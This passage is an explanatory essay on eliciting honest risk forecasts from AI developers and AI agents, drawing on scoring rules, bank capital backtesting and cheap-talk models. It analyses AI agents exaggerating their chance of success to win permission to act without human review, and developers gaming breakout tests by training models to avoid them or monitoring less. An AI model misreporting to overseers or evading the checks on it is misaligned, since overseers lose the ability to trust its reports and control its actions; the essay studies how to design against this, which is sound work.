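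A yes-or-no decision is worse, because a tiny change in a report can reverse it. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if the intended decision jumps by an amount d at a cutoff, the distortion can reach at least d/16, however large the budget. If the chance of approval is meant to jump from 0 to 1, it will be wrong by at least 6 percentage points for some beliefs.

### Sorting developers that exaggerate

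Lovén and Tarkoma reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the regulator knows how much developers value approval relative to accuracy. The regulator cannot charge for approval or change the scoring rule, which might be a public benchmark that someone else runs. It can only choose q(r), the chance of approval for each report. The developer then chooses the report that maximises

γq(r) − βD(p, r)

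Lovén and Tarkoma's main application is an AI agent that asks for permission to act without human review. Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents that are at least 40% likely to succeed, the agent's score is a Brier score, and γ/β is 0.09. If the overseer approves every report of 40% or more, an agent that believes it has a 10% chance is just willing to claim 40%, because the lie worsens its expected score by 0.3², or 0.09, which equals γ/β. The overseer therefore also approves agents that believe their chance is between 10% and 40%.

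The overseer can correct this by raising the bar to 70%. An agent that believes 40% is then indifferent between reporting honestly and claiming 70%. Agents that believe a figure between 40% and 70% gain more from approval than they lose by exaggerating, so they claim 70% and get approved. Agents below 40% would lose more than they gain, so they report honestly and the overseer refuses them. The overseer makes the correct decision every time, even though many of the reports are false. The stricter bar works like the higher pass mark for coached safety tests.

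Lovén and Tarkoma call this stricter bar the reserve. It is the report r₀ at which D(p_min, r₀) = γ/β, where p_min is the lowest probability of success the regulator would accept if it knew the truth. They prove that if such a report exists, the reserve sorts every agent correctly under any strictly proper score. The regulator doesn't need to know how many agents are reliable.

The chance of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff. In the example, it can rise from zero at a report of 40% to certainty at 70%, following the formula (r − 0.4)²/0.09, so an agent that reports 55% would get approval a quarter of the time. If an agent believes 40%, raising its report lowers its expected score by exactly as much as the extra chance of approval is worth. More reliable agents lose less by exaggerating and report 70%, while less reliable ones don't exaggerate. If approval rises too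 slowly near the top, some agents just above 40% stop short of 70%, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the resulting loss is tiny when the slope is only slightly too shallow.

The false reports can still do harm if anyone else relies on them. An insurer that reads "70%" would not know whether the agent believed 40% or 70%. The false reporting would at least be visible in a large group, because improbably many reports would be exactly at the bar.

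### Why a 2% limit is so demanding

The reserve works less well for small risks, because there is little room to set a stricter bar. With a 2% limit on risk, p_min is 0.98, and no developer can report a probability of safety above 1. For a developer at the limit, the largest possible exaggeration is to report 1, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.02² = 0.0004 points. A reserve exists only if γ/β is no larger than this, so a point of accuracy must be worth at least 2,500 times as much as approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a point must be worth at least $250 billion, and at that minimum the regulator can approve only developers that claim zero risk.

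The logarithmic score always has a reserve, because its penalty grows without limit as the stated risk approaches zero. If γ/β is 0.01, the bar is a stated risk of 0.61%. For a $100 million approval, a developer that claims 0.61% and then has an incident must pay about $51 billion, and one that claims less must pay more. The regulator could cap the penalty at about $51 billion by making 0.61% the lowest permitted answer, which would not change whom it approves.

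| Rule, when approval is worth $100 million | Stated risk needed for approval | Penalty if an incident follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine for approved developers | Below 2% | $5 billion |
| Logarithmic score, γ/β = 0.01 | 0.61% or less | $51 billion at 0.61% |
| Brier score, γ/β = 0.0004 | Zero | $250 billion |

No scheme can deter lying with a penalty below $5 billion. A developer at the 2% limit expects an incident only one time in 50, so its expected cost is at most a fiftieth of the penalty. The fixed fine achieves this minimum because a developer can avoid the whole fine by admitting the risk. Under the Brier score, a developer would pay $240 billion after an incident if it had admitted a 2% risk and $250 billion if it had claimed zero, so only the $10 billion difference discourages lying.

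The larger logarithmic penalty does protect the regulator against misjudging the stake. If the regulator assumes approval is worth $100 million but it is really worth $1 billion, the fixed fine lets through developers with risks of up to 20%, while the logarithmic bar lets through only those with risks of up to about 6.6%.

When accuracy matters too little for a reserve to exist, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only some of the developers that report the lowest possible risk. A lower chance of approval makes lying less attractive. Under the Brier score with γ/β at 0.01, the regulator would approve a random 4% of the developers that claim zero risk, and only developers below the 2% limit would make that claim.

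This lottery would reject every dangerous model, along with 96% of the safe ones. In the earlier example, where 80% of models had a 1% risk and the rest 5%, it would gain the public an average of $1.6 million per model, compared with $10 million from approving everything. If only 70% of models were safe, the lottery would gain $1.4 million, which is better than refusing everything but far less than the $35 million a fully informed regulator could gain.

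### When the outcome never arrives

This section has so far assumed that the regulator can compare the forecast with what happened. But catastrophes are rare, so it would have few outcomes to work with. If a developer releases ten models and claims a 1% risk for each, the chance of seeing no incidents is 90% if the claim is true and 82% if the real risk is 2%. A regulator would need more than a thousand comparable releases to distinguish the two reliably. Bank supervisors have many more outcomes to work with, because they can check forecasts of trading losses against results every day.

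In theory, scoring a forecast against a single outcome is enough to make a developer honest, because the developer responds to its expected score, not to its chance of being caught in a false claim. But the regulator must then impose an enormous penalty after one incident without knowing whether the developer lied or was unlucky, and courts and politicians might not allow that.

Refusing a model also prevents the regulator from learning whether it was dangerous. The regulator could score only released models and give refused developers a fixed payoff, as the $5 billion fine does. That can still sort developers, but those with refused models have no incentive to say whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Research on markets that guide decisions, which Lovén and Tarkoma cite, found that eliciting exact forecasts about every option requires giving each option some chance of being chosen. For AI releases,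 the regulator would occasionally have to approve a model that its own developer called dangerous, which no regulator could defend if the danger were a catastrophe. It would also have to count the results of those approvals more heavily to make up for the refusals.

The worst incidents may also leave nobody able to settle the score. The developer could be bankrupt, or the harm could be so great that a fine no longer matters. This encourages understatement even when the developer has no interest in approval. Suppose it always bears the Brier penalty if no incident happens, but expects to pay after only a fraction s of incidents. Its best report is then

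r = p / (p + (1 − p)s)

A developer that believes the risk is 5% and expects to be penalized after only one incident in five will report about 1%. If it expects never to be penalized after an incident, it will report zero, because only the safe outcomes count.

### Scoring warning signs instead

Page (1981), *Incentive Compatibility in Risk Assessment Mechanisms*, proposed scoring forecasts of indicator events, which are linked to the rare event of interest but can be checked sooner. Several assessors compete, and their payments depend on everyone's forecasts and on whether the indicator event happens. Page found payment schemes that make honest forecasting each assessor's best strategy, whatever the others do. The payments in these schemes also balance, so the regulator does not have to subsidise them.

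For an AI developer, an indicator could be an agent breaking out of an isolated test environment within the next three months. A breakout can happen before release, so the regulator gets an outcome even for models it refuses. Breakouts are also much more common than catastrophes, so scoring can work with smaller stakes. If the regulator sets the limit at a 30% chance of a breakout, a reserve exists under the Brier score as long as accuracy is worth about 11 times as much as approval, compared with 2,500 times for a 2% limit. The smallest workable fine falls from $5 billion to about $333 million.

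The regulator still has to decide how the chance of a breakout translates into the risk of a serious incident. If it assumes that one breakout in 15 would lead to such an incident after release, a 30% chance of a breakout means a 2% risk. If the true figure is one in five, the same forecast means a 6% risk. The developer may be the only party that knows the regulator's assumption is wrong, and the score gives it no reason to correct the error.

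Developers can also influence the indicator. A company could train its models to avoid the kind of breakout the regulator counts without making them safer in other ways, or it could monitor its tests less closely so that it records fewer breakouts. Indicator events are therefore most useful when an outside evaluator runs the tests and the developer does not know exactly which tests will count. Even then, they can show only that a developer is honest about common failures, and a catastrophe might have a different cause.

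### What a score could be paid in

A scoring rule needs a reward that the developer values equally whatever the regulator decides, and that the regulator can adjust in fine steps. Review time nearly meets these requirements, since the regulator could respond to a poor forecast by making the developer wait longer for the regulator's next decision. But if each week of delay costs the developer $10 million, the delay would have to last 500 weeks, or almost ten years, to match even the minimum $5 billion penalty. A developer that expected such a delay might leave the market or move elsewhere, and the regulator would then lose its leverage over it.

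A non-monetary reward for accuracy is easiest to find when the reporter is an AI system. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that developers can choose, during training, how strongly to reward a model for accuracy and for getting permission to act. Developers can therefore lower γ/β directly, which a regulator cannot do to a company. The overseer still has to estimate the resulting ratio, and training may not produce a model that weighs the two exactly as intended.

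A regulator can use a lottery to award a prize that is hard to divide, such as a guaranteed place at the front of the review queue. A better forecast earns a higher chance of winning. *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities* (Karni, 2009) describes one version. The developer reports r, its probability that no incident will happen, and the regulator draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is below r, the developer wins the prize if no incident happens. If z is above r, the developer wins with probability z, whether or not an incident happens. By reporting honestly, the developer always gets whichever bet it considers more likely to win.

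Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) turns an ordinary score into a lottery. The regulator calculates the developer's Brier penalty, which lies between 0 and 1, and draws a random number from the same range. The developer wins if the number is higher than the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 gives it a 90% chance of winning.

Under monetary scores, a cautious developer may shade its forecast to avoid the worst penalty. These lotteries solve that problem because they have only one prize, so anyone who wants it maximises the chance of winning, however they feel about risk. But the lottery does not remove the developer's interest in approval. If a developer at the 2% limit claims zero risk, its chance of winning under Hossain and Okui's rule falls by only 0.0004. To deter that claim, the prize would have to be worth 2,500 times as much as approval, the same ratio as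 before. For the breakout forecast with a 30% limit, the prize would have to be worth 11 times as much as approval, which is still far more than a place in a queue is worth.

People may also fail to respond to a lottery as the theory predicts, even when they have no stake in a decision. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested Hossain and Okui's rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They gave participants the starting odds of an event, so the honest answer was known, and varied how much they explained about the incentives. Participants who were told in detail how their answers affected their chances of winning reported falsely more often than those told only that honesty was best, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants simply chose between the lotteries, without reporting a belief, most did not choose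 the one the theory predicts.

A company can hire specialists to work out its best report, so these results may be a poor guide to how a developer would respond. They are more relevant to a regulator that wants forecasts from individual employees. A bias towards the middle would make small risks look larger, whereas a developer's interest in approval leads it to understate risks. The regulator could tell employees that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize and nothing else, as the experimenters did with some participants. That advice would be false for an employee who stands to gain more from the model's release than from the prize.

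## Banks' own risk models as a test of self-reported risk

Banks offer evidence of how companies report risk when the answer affects their business. Since the 1990s, regulators have let the largest banks use their own models to help set how much capital they must hold. Capital is money from shareholders rather than from depositors or lenders, so it absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and national supervisors, agrees on the standards, and each country writes them into its own rules.

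A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital, which banks consider expensive. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) calculated that in 2008 the capital charge for trading risk at the large banks they studied averaged $1.7 billion and equalled, on average, about half of the year's dividends. A bank therefore has a reason to understate its risk, as a developer seeking approval does.

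### How the backtest works

Each day, a bank estimates its value-at-risk, the one-day trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days.

Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the previous 12 months, and the total puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* (January 2023 version) gives each total a multiplier. The supervisor multiplies the model's estimate of losses by this number to calculate the capital the bank needs.

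| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if value-at-risk is 12% too low | Chance if it is 20% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 10% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 63% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |

The last three columns assume that daily results are normally distributed and independent from day to day. A bank that understates its value-at-risk by 12% doubles its expected number of exceptions but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. About one in nine banks that report their risk accurately will leave the green zone by chance. In its *Application guidance*, the Basel Committee concedes that no version of the test could catch every bad model without also flagging many good ones, but it still prefers the test to supervisors' judgement alone.

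The rules make the count hard to manipulate. The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual profits and losses and once using what the previous evening's positions would have earned if the bank had made no trades. The higher count applies. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by failing to produce the data.

The penalty is weaker than it looks, because the higher multiplier mostly cancels what the bank gained by understating its risk. The capital formula published by the Bank for International Settlements now uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. A model that understates volatility lowers this figure along with value-at-risk. Suppose the honest estimate is $100 million, so the bank needs $150 million of capital at the green-zone multiplier of 1.5. If it reports $80 million instead, it needs only $120 million.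 It should then expect about eight exceptions a year, which would raise the multiplier to 1.88 and the requirement back to about $150 million.

The bank eventually holds the capital it should have held from the start, but only after the exceptions have accumulated, when capital may be easier to raise. Supervisors' other powers are a stronger deterrent. A bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound, and a supervisor can forbid a bank in the red zone from using its model. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to a standard formula.

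### Letting the bank name its own limit

Backtests need months of data, and supervisors still have to approve each model. In July 1995 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asked for comments on a simpler scheme called pre-commitment (Federal Register, 1995). The bank chooses how much capital to hold against trading losses over a set period, and if it loses more than that, it faces a penalty that the regulator announced in advance, so the regulator doesn't have to judge the bank's model. Two Federal Reserve economists had developed the theory, which *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) sets out in full.

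Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank c for the quarter, and the bank must pay k for each dollar by which its losses exceed the commitment. Committing one more dollar costs c and saves k if losses turn out to be higher than the commitment. The bank therefore raises its commitment until

probability of exceeding the commitment = c/k

If each dollar of capital costs the bank one cent and each dollar of loss above the reported figure brings a one-dollar penalty, the bank reports a figure that it expects its losses to exceed in one quarter out of 100. This works like a proper scoring rule, except that the bank reports the size of a loss instead of a probability.

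But the regulator has to know c, and c changes. A bank desperately short of capital may value each dollar at five cents for the quarter, and it would then choose a figure it expects to exceed in one quarter out of 20. A bank close to failure may ignore a penalty it doesn't expect to pay. Kupiec and O'Brien's model includes deposit insurance at a fixed price, which makes this problem worse because the bank pays no more for its insurance when it takes more risk.

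The regulator's only penalty could be to announce publicly that the bank had broken its commitment. But then the market would set k. The announcement might cost the bank almost nothing in a calm year and start a run on it in a crisis.

*Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), presented at a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference, describes a pilot in which an international group of ten banking organisations tried pre-commitment. Pre-commitment did not replace the model-based approach, and the Basel Committee's current standards for trading risk still rely on approved models and backtests.

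### How far banks understated their risk

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks understate trading risk when they are short of capital, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that reports its risk accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however much risk it takes, since larger risks should raise its value-at-risk as well as its losses. The overall average was 0.54, slightly below the expected rate, but it varied widely over time. Banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

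Volatile markets could explain much of that rise, so Begley and colleagues controlled for each bank's usual number of exceptions and for conditions in each quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They roughly estimated that such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in the ratio was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

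The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank that already expects to land in the yellow zone has less to lose from one more exception. Banks just above the boundary averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just below it. This gap is consistent with banks responding to the penalty schedule, but the yellow group contained only 24 observations. Exceptions also tend to cluster in turbulent markets, which would produce a similar pattern even if banks weren't acting strategically. A smaller gap remained after the researchers adjusted for conditions in each quarter.

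Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company and each estimates the probability that the company will default within a year. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 shared loans in the United States between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the typical estimate.

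The link between capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which outsiders know more. These figures come from a working paper, but Plosser and Santos's 2018 article, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reports the same pattern. They measured only how much banks' estimates differed and did not check which were right.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on defaults to check banks' own estimates of risk. In 2007, German banks began using their own models to set capital for loans, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a company could therefore borrow from two banks, only one of which used its estimate of the company's default risk to set capital. The study covers the years 2008 to 2012 and includes 45 banks that adopted the new approach.

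For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected how much capital the bank needed. Yet loans in those portfolios defaulted slightly more often than the others. Had the banks used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The banks also charged higher interest on them, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the risk. These figures come from the working paper, and the article that Behn and colleagues published in 2022 also concludes that banks systematically underreported risk.

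The banks may have done this without anyone falsifying an estimate. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the rules changed than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues infer that the incentive made the models less accurate over time, and they say their paper is not about outright fraud. Supervisors had examined and approved every model used to set capital. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at ranking which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

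### Limits on what a model can save

Regulators have responded by limiting how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The main limit in the final Basel III standards is the output floor. A bank adds up its assets, weighted by risk, once with its own models and once with a standard formula. The total it uses to calculate its capital requirement must be at least 72.5% of the standard total. If the standard formula gives $100 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion.

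The floor limits the gain from understating risk, but it doesn't make honesty the best choice. A bank whose honest figure is $90 billion can still understate it by almost a fifth, while one whose honest figure is $60 billion gets no credit for holding such safe assets. Jean-Edouard Colliard argues in a European Central Bank working paper that banks constrained by floors lend less, which raises interest rates and encourages other banks to adopt optimistic models. He prefers penalties aimed at banks with low risk weights.

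The Basel standards also make it easier for a bank to lose permission to use its models. Each trading desk must show that its risk model tracks the gains and losses that the bank's own pricing systems calculate, and a desk that fails badly must use the standard formula instead.

Under the Basel Committee's timetable, the output floor reaches its full level in 2028, but countries have moved at different speeds. American regulators were still proposing new capital rules in March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog.

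### What carries over to AI

A developer that released four models a year would need more than 60 years to produce as many outcomes as a bank's trading desk produces in one. Even in banking, the daily test covers only losses that should occur two or three times a year, not those that could destroy the bank. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had far fewer exceptions than accurate models should produce, but that record did not predict the financial crisis that followed. A developer's clean record would be similarly weak evidence about a much more capable model.

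Developers also stand to lose more than banks by reporting honestly. A bank that reports slightly more risk needs slightly more capital, whereas a developer whose estimate rises from 1.9% to 2.1% loses the whole release. If banks understated their risk by a fifth or more to save some capital, despite years of default data and regular checks, a regulator should not expect AI developers to be more accurate. But the size of the banks' errors is weak evidence of how large a developer's would be.

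An output floor for AI would need a standard starting estimate. Suppose a regulator used public tests to assign each model a baseline risk, and let the developer's own evidence reduce it by at most 27.5%. A model with a baseline of 2.5% could get down to 1.8% and pass the 2% limit, but one with a baseline of 5% could get no lower than 3.6%. However, nobody has enough data to set the baseline accurately. Tests that rank models correctly by danger would not be enough, since the German banks' models ranked borrowers well and still understated their risk.

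Plosser and Santos's method is easier to transfer because it doesn't require data on outcomes. A regulator could give several outside evaluators the same access to a model as its developer, ask all of them, including the developer, for the probability of a specified incident, and look for developers whose figures are consistently the lowest. Agreement would be less informative, because evaluators might report what they expect others to say, as Plosser and Santos warn banks might do when facing such comparisons.

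A regulator could also compare a developer's estimate with its conduct, as Behn and colleagues compared default estimates with interest rates. A developer that reports a 1% risk but buys insurance priced for 5% would need to explain the difference. The regulator would have to use such evidence carefully, because a developer that expects its precautions to count against it may take fewer of them.

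Banks understated their risk most when they were short of capital and had the most trouble raising more. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that is running out of money or about to lose its lead to a rival, so its estimates deserve the most scrutiny when a delay would do it the most harm.

The rule on missing data needs the least adaptation. If a developer switched off monitoring during a safety test or lost the logs, the regulator could count the test as a failure. The developer then couldn't reduce its recorded number of breakouts by monitoring less closely.

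## Reports backed only by reputation

Some regulators can neither reward accuracy nor check a report, so they must rely on the developer's word, which game theorists call cheap talk. Such reports are useless if every developer wants approval regardless of its model's risk. But regulators often choose between degrees of restriction, and a developer that would itself lose from an incident wants tighter limits on a more dangerous model, though not as tight as the regulator would like. In that case, the developer's report can be partly informative.

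### How much a regulator can believe

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose restriction runs from 0 (unrestricted release) to 1 (nobody may use the model, even inside the company). Levels in between might limit access to vetted customers or require extra safeguards. Only the developer knows the right level, x, and the regulator considers every level equally likely. The regulator wants to impose x, but the developer wants x − b, where b measures their conflict of interest.

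Suppose b is 0.1. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer whose model should be rated 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the developer would then report 0.4, and the numbers would soon become meaningless.

Two broad messages can survive, however. Suppose the developer says "low" when x is below some cutoff a, and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds with the middle of the range, which is a/2 after "low" and (1 + a)/2 after "high". A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so the level it wants must be halfway between them:

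a − b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = 1/4 + a/2

This gives a = 1/2 + 2b, or 0.7 when b is 0.1. The regulator imposes 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer whose model warrants 0.8 would prefer 0.7. It admits the danger and says "high" because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. The response to "low" would be too lax even for its own interests.

When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1 and no developer ever says "high". A smaller b allows more messages. Each range must be 4b wider than the range above it, so N messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The last column of the table assumes that the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error.

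| Conflict of interest (b) | Most messages possible | Range of x behind each message | Reduction in the regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | None |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7; 0.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; 0.87 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0 to 0.36; 0.36 to 0.64; 0.64 to 0.84; 0.84 to 0.96; 0.96 to 1 | 92% |

These are upper limits. There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores whatever the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

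The most reassuring message always covers the widest range. Even when five messages are possible, it covers more than a third of all cases, while the most alarming covers only 4%. A regulator should therefore learn much more from an alarming report than from a reassuring one.

### What "very low" tells a reader

Developers' published risk ratings look a lot like these messages. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, rated overall alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is the danger that a model will act harmfully in ways its developer did not intend. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a newer model, changed the rating to "low rather than very low".

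The summaries of these reports give no probability for either "very low" or "low". A regulator with a 2% limit could not tell whether either one was under that limit. It could infer only that Anthropic's estimate of the risk had risen past some unknown threshold.

The assessment can also worsen without crossing the line. Anthropic had earlier called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* gives Opus 5's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a group that includes Opus 4.6. Without that comparison, a reader who saw "very low" both times would have missed the increase. An increase would also be easy to miss in the cheap-talk model, where the mildest message covers the widest range.

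Anthropic attributed the September change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That reason was not specific to the new model, so a reader might wonder whether "very low" had been right for Opus 5. The change is some evidence that Anthropic adjusts its ratings in response to bad news. It would have been stronger evidence if Anthropic had made it before the disclosures, when readers had less reason to expect it.

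The coarse wording may also be honest. If a safety team's estimates range from 0.1% to 3%, publishing a single figure of 0.7% would imply more precision than anyone has. The figure that Feynman got from the manager at Marshall was worse than no number. A vague phrase can also overstate what is known. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic was more confident in its "very low" rating for that model than its methods justified, though the post does not claim that the model was unsafe.

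An uncertain developer can still define its words. It could say that "very low" means a probability below 0.5%, or publish the full range of its staff's estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the discretion in these policies may be sensible when the science is so uncertain.

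Developers may also be vague out of legal caution. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to violate. So vague wording alone doesn't prove that a developer is hiding something. A regulator would learn more by asking the developer to define its ratings before applying them, since a developer that was merely uncertain would have less reason to refuse than one that was hiding something.

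### Wanting to look well informed

So far the developer has cared only about the regulator's decision. A developer that also wants a reputation for accuracy still may not report honestly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that wanting such a reputation distorts forecasts even when the forecaster has no stake in the decision.

Suppose everyone expects 10 AI agents to break out of test environments across the industry next quarter. One developer's private evidence, taken alone, points to 20. If its evidence and the common expectation are equally reliable, its honest forecast is 15.

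Readers who trust that forecast can infer that the developer's evidence pointed to 20. But the developer expects only 15 breakouts, so it expects its evidence to look wrong by 5. If it forecasts 12.5 instead, readers will infer that its evidence pointed to 15, and if 15 breakouts then happen, the developer will seem to have had perfect information.

Readers who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster can then credibly say whether its evidence is above or below the common expectation, but not by how much. If the common expectation is 10, with a standard deviation of 5, readers who hear "above" will raise their estimate to about 13, whether the developer's evidence pointed to 11 or to 30. So a developer may end up giving only coarse ratings even if it doesn't mind what the regulator decides.

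This problem would disappear if readers could commit to judging the developer only by the size of its forecast error, because an honest forecast would then give the developer the best expected result. A regulator can make that commitment by publishing a scoring formula in advance, but ordinary readers can't, since they will use whatever they can infer about the quality of the developer's evidence.

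The temptation to stay close to the common view also depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Better evidence justifies bigger departures from what everyone expects, so a forecaster that knows its evidence is good may exaggerate to show this. Developers probably know more than outsiders about the quality of their own tests, but we can't tell from the theory whether they would be more tempted to exaggerate or to stay close to the common view.

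### Wanting to look unbiased

A developer may care more about seeming trustworthy than about seeming expert. The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that this concern can lead an honest adviser to withhold the truth when a biased adviser would say the same thing.

Suppose half of developers are candid, the other half call every model safe, and half of all models are safe. If the candid developers tell the truth, three-quarters of reports will be "safe", and only a third of those will come from candid developers, but every report of danger will come from a candid developer.

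A candid developer with a safe model can therefore give a false warning to raise the regulator's estimate of the chance that it is candid from one in three to certainty. That could be worthwhile if the developer cares less about releasing this model than about being believed when it reports on a more important one. The example assumes that the outcome arrives too late to show that an honest report of "safe" was true. Once the regulator realises that candid developers give false warnings, it will trust warnings less too. Morris found that if the adviser cares enough about its future reputation, its advice conveys no information.

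Even a candid developer may leave out a real danger to protect its reputation if readers might suspect it of alarmism. They may think, for instance, that it is exaggerating the danger to advertise how powerful its model is, or to win rules that would burden smaller rivals.

### Why a prize for the best forecaster backfires

A regulator or newspaper might try to strengthen reputations by ranking developers and naming the most accurate one. If only first place matters, the ranking rewards extreme forecasts.

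Suppose the true chance of a breakout is 30%, and two rivals forecast 20% and 40%. The rival that said 40% wins if a breakout happens, and the one that said 20% wins if it doesn't. A third developer that correctly says 30% can never win, but it could win 70% of the time by saying 19%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that in extreme cases even a perfect forecaster has no chance of winning.

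The problem is worse for rare harms. If an incident has a 2% chance of happening, the developer that claims the lowest risk will win the contest 98% of the time, so the contest would mostly publicise whichever company was most reassuring.

Rewarding each developer according to its own score avoids this, as does giving each its own prize lottery. Witkowski and colleagues also designed a single-prize contest in which honesty is the best strategy. Its chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of forecast events grows, so it would suit forecasts of frequent breakouts better than forecasts of rare catastrophes.

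Ottaviani and Sørensen found a milder form of exaggeration in contests with many entrants. Winning is more valuable when few others have made the same correct forecast, so each entrant shifts its forecast away from the common expectation. In the earlier example, the developer whose honest forecast was 15 breakouts would submit 16.2. Readers who know how the contest works can correct for this, because entrants with different evidence still make different forecasts.

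### What professional forecasters do

Economic forecasters face both temptations because they want to seem accurate and to beat their competitors. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) examines 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product, published in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated how far forecasters with private evidence departed from the common expectation. If that evidence pointed to growth one percentage point higher than everyone expected, an honest forecaster should have raised the forecast by 0.13 points, because the evidence was weak. The forecasters raised it by 0.27 points, about twice as much. In the fitted model, competition accounted for nearly all of the forecasters' motivation, and the weight on looking accurate was too small to distinguish from zero.

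The sample size is misleading because the sample contains only 33 annual outcomes. Marinovic and colleagues also concede that their calculation unrealistically treats the observations as independent. They add that overconfidence would produce the same pattern and that their estimate may be too high if forecasters began with different expectations.

Anonymous forecasts make the result harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts without names. If forecasters exaggerate to win publicity, their forecasts should be closer together when they are anonymous. Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts were even more spread out than the named ones. Forecasters may send the survey the same numbers they prepared for publication, but the comparison does not support the idea that removing names restores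 honesty.

Other studies that Marinovic and colleagues review suggest that the distortion changes over a career. Younger stock analysts tend to stay closer to the consensus, as they would if they still had reputations to earn. Owen Lamont (2002) found that older, more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts.

### When a good name is worth protecting

These distortions concern how forecasters present their evidence. Reputation may still deter an outright lie if the developer expects to lose more future trust than it gains from approval. Let V be the value of its good name over the coming years, e the extra chance that a lie will destroy that good name, and k the chance that the developer will still be around to suffer the loss. Lying pays if

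γ > e × k × V

If approval is worth $100 million, a good name is worth $1 billion, e is 20% and k is 80%, a lie costs the developer $160 million on average, which is more than approval is worth, so the developer does better by being honest. If e falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $40 million and the developer lies. Exposure is more likely when forecasts are frequent, outcomes come quickly and the public record is clear, and the developer loses more from it when it has a long future ahead.

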